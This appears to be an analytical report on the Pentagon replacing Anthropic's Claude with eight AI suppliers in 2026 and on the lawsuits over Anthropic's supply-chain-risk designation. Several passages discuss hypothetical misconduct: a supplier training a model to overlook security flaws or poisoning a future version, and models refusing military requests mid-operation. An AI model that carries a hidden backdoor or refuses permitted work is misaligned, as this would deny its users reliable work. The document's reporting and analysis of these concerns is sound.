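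Michael's fear of a "rogue developer" could also apply to Google, where hundreds of employees had just protested against classified work. Nothing suggests that any of them would tamper with Gemini, but Google signing a contract does not change their views. Testing and internal security protect against one angry engineer better than a promise from the company's executives does.

Anthropic also had less power to limit the Pentagon than the word "veto" implies. Its usage policy was only a contractual promise. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The military's version included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Claude might still refuse a request because of its training, as any model might. In the public health case, Anthropic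 worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The Pentagon did not apply the premise consistently either. Officials accepted OpenAI's control over its own safety systems but treated Anthropic's two limits as unacceptable. They may have trusted OpenAI more or found its limits easier to accept. Those are ordinary reasons to prefer one supplier, but they don't make the other supplier a threat to national security.

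Stanley's own argument provides the best reply. A limit is most dangerous when only one model is available, because no other model can do the forbidden task. With several models, the Pentagon can use Gemini or ChatGPT for work that Anthropic does not allow and keep Claude for the rest. Each new supplier therefore makes Anthropic's limits less important and weakens the Pentagon's reason for removing Anthropic.

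Dividing the work like this would require someone to decide which tasks each model may do, and Michael had a fair point that a department of three million people cannot foresee every case. Staff in a hurry would sometimes pick the wrong model. It would be reasonable to keep Claude out of missile defense and other systems that might need to act without a human, but that is no reason to stop an analyst from using it to summarize a foreign intelligence report, which Anthropic's terms already allowed.

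## New suppliers and the replacement of Claude, May to December 2026

On 1 May, three days after Stanley spoke to CNBC, the Pentagon announced that Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX would put their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and nominally had eight classified suppliers in place of one, but only three of the eight could offer an established rival to Claude. The other five mainly supplied cloud hosting or open models, and one of those five had not yet released a model.

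### What the eight companies supply

The War Department's press release of 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". On CNBC that day, Michael divided them more usefully into makers of proprietary models, makers of open-source models, and infrastructure providers "like Microsoft and AWS" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

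The table sorts the companies by what they probably supply. The Pentagon has not published the contracts, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products they cover.

| Company | Main product | Could it take over Claude's work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT models | Yes |
| Google | Gemini models, and cloud hosting | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok models | Yes |
| Nvidia | Chips, and open Nemotron models | Possibly some of it |
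| Reflection | Open models | Not before October, when it released its first |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud hosting | No, but it can host a model that does |
| Microsoft | Cloud hosting | No, but it can host a model that does |
| Oracle | Cloud hosting | No, but it can host a model that does |

SpaceX is on the list because it acquired Grok when it merged with xAI earlier in 2026. The Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI by July 2025, and all three had agreements for classified use before 1 May. xAI reached its agreement by 23 February, four days before the order against Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites in a letter to Hegseth. The May announcement therefore added five companies but no new maker of a leading proprietary model.

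Nvidia is best known for its chips, but its agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which it designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, according to the technology site TechSpot. The models are open, so Pentagon engineers can inspect and modify them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this openness improves security. Nvidia stands to gain from this argument, but an open model does give the Pentagon a copy that the supplier can't take back.

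Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, also planned to make open models. It had not released a frontier model when it signed with the Pentagon, and three weeks later its chief executive, Misha Laskin, was still promising one for later in the year, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested that the Pentagon might get private test versions. In July, Warren asked Hegseth what criteria his department had used to choose a company with no public model.

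Reflection released its first model, Beam, on 16 October, five and a half months after the announcement. The newsletter Turing Post reported that Beam handles only text, so it could not take over work that involves satellite photographs or drone footage. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027, and Reflection may be more interested in selling that one.

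The three cloud companies cannot replace Claude with hosting alone, though Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. Hosting still matters to the Pentagon's resilience, because the Pentagon can keep using a model that runs on two clouds if it loses one of them.

Oracle's Rand Waldron said in an interview carried by Defense One that defense officials were asking cloud providers to connect their systems. An office could then keep its data on one cloud and use a model on another. Waldron also said of the Pentagon, "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers."

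He expected those four to specialize, with different models for writing code, analyzing data, managing supplies and choosing targets. This is Stanley's turkey argument, and it has the same weakness, because specialized models may be poor substitutes for one another.

The suppliers also depend on one another. In June, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 to use chips in its Colossus 2 data center, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), which also mentions similar agreements involving Anthropic and Google. An outage at Colossus 2 could delay the next version of a model, but it would not disable one that the Pentagon had already installed on its own networks. SpaceX, which competes with Reflection for the same military work, can also cancel the deal at 90 days' notice after the first three months.

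### How firm the agreements were

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract on 1 May and others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon gave no prices and no dates for when the models would be available. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was now approved for secret and more highly classified networks, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had their authorizations or some were only on a fast track toward them.

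Two months later, Warren was still asking for the text. She wanted to know whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language that it refused to Anthropic. Her last two questions, which bear directly on Stanley's argument, were how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a job and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. Without such tests, an office cannot know whether its second model is good enough to replace its first.

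The Pentagon may have wanted the agreements partly as leverage over Anthropic. Warren quotes a *New York Times* report that officials "hope the new deals will push Anthropic to drop its reservations" about "any lawful use". If the report is right, officials had not ruled out taking Anthropic back as a supplier. They could have wanted a backup as well, since a buyer with alternatives can bargain harder. But they would have had no reason to bargain if they had simply decided that Anthropic was dangerous.

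An unnamed Pentagon official gave Redmond Channel Partner (2026) a broader account, saying that the department had been working since late 2025 to expand its AI terms with large suppliers and wanted to avoid depending on one vendor "or one company's restrictions". That date is consistent with Michael's statement in December that he wanted four companies' models at every classification level.

Michael gave the same two motives on CNBC. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and then that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". Only the second complaint is specific to Anthropic, since the first would apply to any sole supplier, however cooperative.

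"But never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," he told a technology conference in Washington soon afterwards, according to Defense One. He was explaining why he had been unable to turn on other models quickly when the dispute began, so he probably had classified networks mainly in mind. Taken literally, though, the promise was already broken, because the Pentagon's unclassified portal had only Google's models and would have no others for months. Hegseth's January strategy did not require a second supplier on any network, and neither did the May press release, so a future official who found one model much better or cheaper than the rest could go back to relying on it alone.

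Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who had described how slowly the department changes software, called the agreements "a step in the right direction" and "long overdue". She thought having several models would help with automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, because users who can put the same question to two models see where the answers differ and learn that each makes mistakes. Neither Stanley nor Michael had stressed this benefit. To get it, the Pentagon has to give the same people access to more than one model, which a working backup also requires.

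### GenAI.mil: more users, still one supplier

Gemini was the only frontier model on GenAI.mil from 9 December 2025 until 31 August 2026, when Grok and ChatGPT joined it. By early February, five of the six services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, according to PubKGroup's *Five Out of Six Military Branches Have Elevated GenAI.mil*, which relays a DefenseScoop report. A spokesperson told Vincent that the Navy had made it "the mandated platform" for all its users.

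Most of the figures officials have published for the portal's use are running totals of everyone who has ever used it. The clearest measure of regular use came in September, when the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

| Date (2026) | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
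| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | 1.1 million | Total so far | PubKGroup |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | Total so far | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million | Total so far | War Department |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | Daily users, in Michael's words | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | More than 1.6 million | Total so far | CDAO |
| September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

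Michael's figure for June is almost certainly a total number of users as well. He said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. But only about 1.6 million people had ever used the portal by the end of that month, so Michael's claim would require more than nine in ten of them to use it every day.

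His starting point was also different. The 80,000 users he gave for December were, according to Rogelberg, staff using commercial AI tools of any kind, rather than people who had tried GenAI.mil and kept using it. The portal grew quickly, but dividing one of these numbers by the other does not give its growth rate.

This growth made the Pentagon more dependent on Google. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that took staff five hours with AI instead of 200. An office that plans its year around five-hour reports cannot easily go back to the old process if it loses access to the model. By May, users had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents on the portal, where Gemini was then the only frontier model. ChatGPT's arrival did not automatically make those agents work with a different model, so some staff may have to rebuild theirs to switch.

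The Pentagon had agreed in February to add ChatGPT. Months of security testing delayed its release until the end of August, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The first version offered chat, file handling, shared projects and custom chatbots, and was meant mainly for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. The Pentagon planned to add more features later.

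OpenAI's models therefore reached classified networks months before they reached the unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, although unclassified systems have easier security rules. The portal serves far more people, which may explain some of the extra time. But the classified work had a deadline, because the February order required officials to remove the existing model. Nothing forced them to find a second supplier for GenAI.mil, where they were happy with the first. If fear of relying on one vendor had determined the schedule, the portal, with more than a million users, would have been an obvious place to start.

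When DefenseScoop asked about the new models in August, an unnamed official repeated a line from the May press release, saying that the department would "continue to build an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", Vincent reported. The claim was better supported by then, because users could open three companies' models on the same site and losing one would no longer leave them without any.

### How long it took to replace Claude

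President Trump had given the Pentagon six months from 27 February, until late August, to phase out Anthropic's products, but the chief information officer's memorandum set the deadline at the start of September. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

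On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. It could have been the share of systems, users or computing tasks, which might be very different figures. The remaining tenth probably included some of the hardest cases, since officials had already had six months to deal with the easy ones.

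The Pentagon then finished close to Michael's new date. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the South Korean news site inews24. The site says the change came about two months late because Claude was built into so many systems. But it gives the original target as the end of August, which would make the delay about five weeks at most. It does not say which day the Pentagon stopped, so the work may have ended on schedule in September or a few days later.

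In March, Michael had been "pretty confident" of replacing Claude within six months, while Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security had said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved everything in a little over seven months, missing Michael's estimate by a few weeks.

The most surprising case is Maven, which was among the first systems to move off Claude even though Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows with Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had strong reasons to hurry, because Maven is one of its most important military products, and it had the engineers to do the work. Smaller offices that had built their own tools around Claude had neither the same incentive nor the engineers.

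The change may have been disruptive even though it was finished on schedule. Michael had also promised "minimal" disruption, and he told reporters in September that the transition had "been great". But the Pentagon has not published how much work staff did by hand during the change, what the migration cost, or how often the new models made mistakes that Claude would not have made.

Some users had also not rushed to replace Claude because they hoped the government and Anthropic would settle. They had less reason to wait after 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

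In his September remarks, Michael separated two arguments he had combined in May. He said the Pentagon's reliance on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", leaving soldiers with an inferior tool. This argument is better than his earlier one about sabotage because it doesn't assume that the supplier is hostile, and it also applies to Claude's replacements.

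### Which models took over

In September, Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as replacements. He said Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them".

Michael was relaying users' impressions. He gave no test results and did not say how many users he had heard from. He was also defending a decision he had helped to make. Anthropic delivers a fixed model to the Pentagon, which was removing it, so users may have been making an uneven comparison between a new ChatGPT and a Claude that was many months old. Speed is also little indication of accuracy. In March a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

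Still, Michael's remarks are useful evidence that Maven's users had more than one new model available. If the same people can do the same job with ChatGPT or Grok, the Pentagon has the kind of backup that Stanley's argument supports. The evidence would be stronger if Michael had said that units practice switching between them.

One official at the same conference had a very different impression. This person paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained mostly about the tools around the model. GenAI.mil did not let this person build agents, connect other software or use AI inside an email inbox, and a better model or a fourth supplier would not fix those problems. The Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents suggests that others could build some kind of agent, or that officials use the word loosely.

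It is not known how much of Claude's classified work went to Gemini, because neither Google nor the Pentagon has published a figure. Michael said in March that Gemini would be the next model after OpenAI's, CNBC's unnamed source said in April that it was in use on classified work, and Tech Times listed Google among the companies whose models the Pentagon was testing in June. The inews24 report's subheading names OpenAI and Google as the replacements. Its text says the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, but it reports increased use only of OpenAI's tools. In September, Michael mentioned Gemini only once, as an example of a model that might fall behind.

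OpenAI therefore probably gained the most from Anthropic's removal, and Google gained less than the April headlines suggested. This would be a problem for Stanley's argument if the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies but still sent most of its classified work to one of them because users preferred it. Their preference would be reasonable, and it would do no harm as long as somebody kept the other models installed and up to date. But Hegseth's strategy ties future funding mainly to use and results, which makes it hard to justify paying for a backup that is little used.

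### Using Mythos while dropping Anthropic

While officials were removing Claude, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, to find and fix software flaws across the US government. OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps* reports that Michael confirmed this and said the Pentagon still planned to remove Anthropic's products in the coming months. The Pentagon had access through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organizations use the unreleased model for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, Mythos can find flaws that programmers have missed for decades.

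Michael played down Anthropic's role. "The Mythos moment is really a cyber moment," he said at the Washington conference where he made his "never again" promise. He meant that other companies would soon have models with similar abilities and that the government had to prepare for all of them. That may be a good reason to study Mythos, but it does not explain why the Pentagon trusted the model with government software when its own chief information officer said Anthropic's AI was an unacceptable risk on any Pentagon system.

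One possible defense is that finding flaws is a safer job than advising on military operations for a model whose maker the Pentagon distrusts. Engineers can look at the code to see whether a flaw that Mythos reports is real, but they cannot check operational advice so easily, especially in a hurry. However, checking the reported flaws does not show whether Mythos missed others. If Anthropic had wanted to harm the military, as Michael feared in his memorandum of 2 March, it could have trained the model to overlook a few important ones. The Pentagon evidently thought this unlikely, or thought that the flaws Mythos did find were worth the risk.

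Either judgment is sensible, and either one weakens the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to use at all. The chief information officer had allowed exceptions where no "viable alternative" existed, and Mythos may have been one. If so, the Pentagon was again relying on a single company for an important job while promising never to do so. Such reliance is hard to avoid when one supplier's tool is clearly the best available.

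The inews24 account of the October cutoff does not mention Mythos, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon gave that up too.

### Dependence on the industry and on Palantir

Later in October, Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins argued in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the Pentagon had misunderstood its problem. They accepted that it had "won the immediate fight" with Anthropic and that the new agreements seemed to give it more control over how it used the models. But they thought that it still depended far too much on technology companies as a group, and that adding more companies did not change this.

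Toh and Mullins begin their argument with the Second World War, when government planners set the terms on which industry produced weapons. From the late 1970s the government outsourced more and more of its technology development, and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems and to manage the companies that did. Officials expected competition to make everything faster and cheaper, but after the Cold War the defense industry merged into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. Hegseth tells much the same story about weapons makers, but he concludes that the Pentagon should buy more from commercial companies, while Toh and Mullins want it to rebuild some of the skills it lost.

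The Maven Smart System is their main example. The military paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the United States and its allies. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and the AI tools that turn the data into recommended targets. A language model is only one of those tools. Toh and Mullins write that because the military mostly rents this technology, it has limited ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data flows behind decisions about whom to strike.

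They are less convincing about Claude. They call it "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology, but the two reports they link to on the difficulty of removing it date from March. Michael's figures from September and the BBC's report from October suggest that it had. Their doubt about whether the replacements are adequate may still be justified, since the Pentagon has published no comparison with Claude.

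Maven's quick move off Claude is the Pentagon's best answer to its critics. Palantir changed the model inside the military's most important AI software within months, during a war, and users apparently carried on. So no AI company can now force its terms on the Pentagon by threatening to withdraw a model from Maven, as long as its rivals accept different terms. The Pentagon can also argue that competition among those companies has produced better models than its own engineers could build, and that it can keep the open models from Nvidia and Reflection. Toh and Mullins would let the military keep buying commercial technology, but they want the government to develop and maintain key parts of the system itself, above all the data. They admit that this would be less efficient at first and cost more.

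But the same episode supports their point about Palantir. As the models inside Maven become easier to swap, the Pentagon's choice of models depends more on Palantir, the one company that connects them. None of the eight agreements was with Palantir, and the Pentagon did not present any of them as a way to replace Maven. Hegseth's plan to make Maven a permanent program would tie the military to it more closely.

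His January strategy offers a partial remedy by requiring suppliers to open their interfaces to other companies. If program managers enforce this rule on Palantir, the Pentagon could choose its own models for Maven and perhaps eventually move its data to a Palantir competitor. Switching to a competitor would be much harder than replacing Claude, because the military would have to transfer years of stored data and retrain tens of thousands of users. Palantir would also have a strong reason not to help, which it does not have when the Pentagon replaces Claude.

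## What the courts decided about excluding Anthropic, March to November 2026

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March 2026, as officials were starting to remove Claude. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost its challenge to the other in Washington in September, and that designation was still keeping Claude out of Pentagon work in November. The courts disagreed about whether Hegseth could treat the company as a danger to national security, but nobody in either case disputed that he could buy AI from someone else.

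### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two similar laws, but challenges under them go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to seek review in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco.

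| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Hegseth could do with it | Keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding troops | Keep a supplier out of Pentagon work in general, immediately if the danger is urgent |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Disputed: the appeals judges disagreed about whether it covers a supplier that openly enforces its own terms |
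| Safeguards | He must find that no milder measure would do, and explain this to Congress | According to Anthropic, notice and a chance to respond |
| Court | San Francisco | Washington |

The Pentagon needs neither law to change suppliers, because it can cancel a contract, let it run out or choose another bidder. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, pointed out that the Pentagon had not wound down its relationship with Anthropic this way. A designation also keeps the supplier out of products that other companies sell to the Pentagon and officially marks it as a security risk.

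The § 3252 designation's effect on other companies is also limited. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said that if the Pentagon objected to such use, it could tell its contractors so by other means, but not by relying on the designation.

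### The spring rulings

Lin ruled first, suspending the two posts and the § 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), she gave examples of how broad the government's restrictions were. Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude. Under Hegseth's post, a company that used Claude for a customer service chatbot could not be a defense contractor. Neither restriction has any obvious connection to the safety of a military network.

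The German broadcaster DW reported that Lin said the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticizing it in public. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency pause, and both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

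On 8 April three judges in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The United States was then at war with Iran.

After that, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts, but other federal agencies could use Claude. The Pentagon could also keep removing Claude under the designation that Lin had not suspended.

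The April judges somewhat overstated what Anthropic was asking for. Suspending the designation would have let other contractors keep supplying products that contained Claude, which the Pentagon could have accepted or refused. Like Lin's injunction, it would not have forced the Pentagon to buy Claude. Anthropic also argued that the government was contradicting itself, because the Pentagon was requiring the company to supply Claude for up to six more months while banning other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

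### Lin's August ruling

On 27 August, Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or bar it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

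This freedom became an argument against the designation. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin noted an obvious alternative, removing Claude through ordinary purchasing powers with the help Amodei had repeatedly offered. Hegseth had declared that nothing milder would work but had not explained why. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires.

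The Pentagon replied that ordinary rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or barred. Her example is weakened by an exception in the rule she cited for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. But the Pentagon can also put conditions in its own contracts, such as requiring Palantir to keep Claude out of Maven.

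Lin also considered whether the government had acted as a customer or used its power to govern. When officials are deciding whom to do business with, courts give them more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech, weighing the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work, told private companies to cut ties with it and publicly made an example of it. She added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

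Lawyers for several civilian agencies said the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models," which would have been lawful. Lin rejected that description because one agency after another had announced that it was dropping Claude to carry out the president's order, most of them within hours.

The order of events also counted against Hegseth. He announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the memorandum justifying it the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on Tuesday. Before that Monday, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic, and it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon's regulations also call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said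 reorganizations in 2025 had given his office this job for AI.

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But by 24 March he was writing only about the risk from new versions of Claude.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers had also said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing, yet Hegseth had asked it only to sign.

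Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked the authority to give the order. She also ruled for several agencies that had played no part in the ban or had taken only temporary steps. But she refused to pause her ruling for even seven days, because the government had already been obeying her spring injunction for five months. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

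### Katsas's majority opinion

The Washington judges had heard arguments on 19 May. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, doubted that they could overrule Hegseth. Katsas said of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box."

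On 25 September the appeals court upheld the § 4713 designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers if the Pentagon or its contractors kept building the model into Pentagon systems. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

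Katsas then considered what such restrictions could do in wartime. He wrote that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which could make important operations fail, according to a Reuters story carried by Defense News. Anthropic had warned that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Katsas left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

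This reasoning applies even if Anthropic planned no sabotage. A model can refuse a request because its maker trained it to be cautious, and an officer in the middle of an operation may not care why. Such a refusal is a more plausible danger than the one in Michael's memorandum. But it is different from a shutdown, and the government did not rebut evidence in the San Francisco case that Anthropic could not switch Claude off once the Pentagon had it.

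A refusal also matters less when other models can do the job, and by the day of the ruling most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to them. Those models can refuse requests too, so Katsas's argument is a good reason to test how often each model refuses military requests and to keep a second one ready, but a weaker reason to exclude one company.

The majority also found that the Pentagon had not retaliated against Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because on 24 February he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted his terms and did not ask it to stop talking about AI safety.

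Lin's explanation accounts better for what happened next. A disagreement over one contract does not explain why Trump banned Claude from every agency, or why Hegseth ordered companies to cut ties with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military. The Washington judges reviewed only the § 4713 designation, which is narrower than the package Lin considered. Hegseth may have had a real objection to Anthropic's terms and also wanted to punish it for arguing in public.

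### Henderson's dissent

Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. In her dissent she read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Its history, she wrote, concerned hostile states and not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a risk, apparently because someone left out a "not".)

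Lin had read § 3252 similarly, as aimed at "covert acts or hacks". The distinction matters in practice as well as in law, because a buyer who knows about a limit can plan around it, negotiate or go elsewhere, but can't do any of these about hidden sabotage. The difficulty with Henderson's reading is that a planner can know about a limit in general without knowing which request Claude will refuse on a particular day. Even so, buyers normally handle an unpredictable product by testing it or choosing another.

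### The argument the government did not use

Pentagon officials said publicly for much of 2026 that they should never have relied on one AI supplier. That point does not appear in the government arguments Lin recorded or in published accounts of Katsas's opinion. Lin's order covers the government's loss of trust in Anthropic, the difficulty of seeing inside an AI model and the fear that the company might "poison" a future version. The government's main brief in Washington, at almost 13,000 words, may have mentioned dependence on one supplier, but the issue was evidently not central to the case.

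Dependence on a single model would have been an awkward argument for excluding Anthropic. Under § 3252, Hegseth had to show that no milder measure would reduce the risk, and adding a second model, which Michael was already arranging, was a milder way to reduce that dependence. The government would also have had to admit how badly it needed Claude while telling judges that Claude was too dangerous to keep.

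The April judges came closest to addressing reliance on one supplier when they worried about courts deciding "how, and through whom" the Pentagon got its AI. They treated that concern as a reason not to intervene, and did not suggest that the Pentagon had to exclude Anthropic to have more suppliers.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the appeals court, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

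The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to take the case, because it had reversed its own earlier rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene in a case about military technology. But Anthropic can also point to a dissent and to a conflicting ruling in California.

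### What each outcome would change

If Anthropic loses, Claude will stay out of Pentagon systems, and out of the products contractors build for them, unless officials lift the designation. After such a ruling, if Google or OpenAI objected to a use of its model, Hegseth could threaten it with the same designation as well as the loss of its contract.

That would help him get the terms he wants, but it could make keeping several suppliers harder. Anthropic told the appeals court that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. So far the fear has not kept large companies away. Eight made agreements for classified work by 1 May, while the § 4713 designation was in force. A smaller company that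 depends on civilian customers might be more cautious, because it has more to lose from being called a security risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

If Anthropic wins in Washington, the Pentagon will still not have to buy from it. Hegseth can keep demanding "any lawful use" terms, and Anthropic would probably refuse them again. But an official who wanted Claude as an additional model could negotiate for it like any other product, and Palantir could offer it as an option. Engineers would then have to reconnect Claude to the systems they had spent seven months removing it from.

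Anthropic would also have to keep its victory in San Francisco. If a higher court restored the § 3252 designation, the designation alone could keep Claude off the national security systems where it was once the only frontier model. Anthropic therefore needs to win both cases to get back onto classified networks. Reversing Lin's ruling on Trump's order would matter more to civilian agencies, which would lose the right to choose Claude.

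In a June memorandum, Trump barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, Constantin reported. The rule applies to Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and it covers the sudden shutdown that Michael feared in March. But it does not stop a model from refusing a request because of how its maker trained it.
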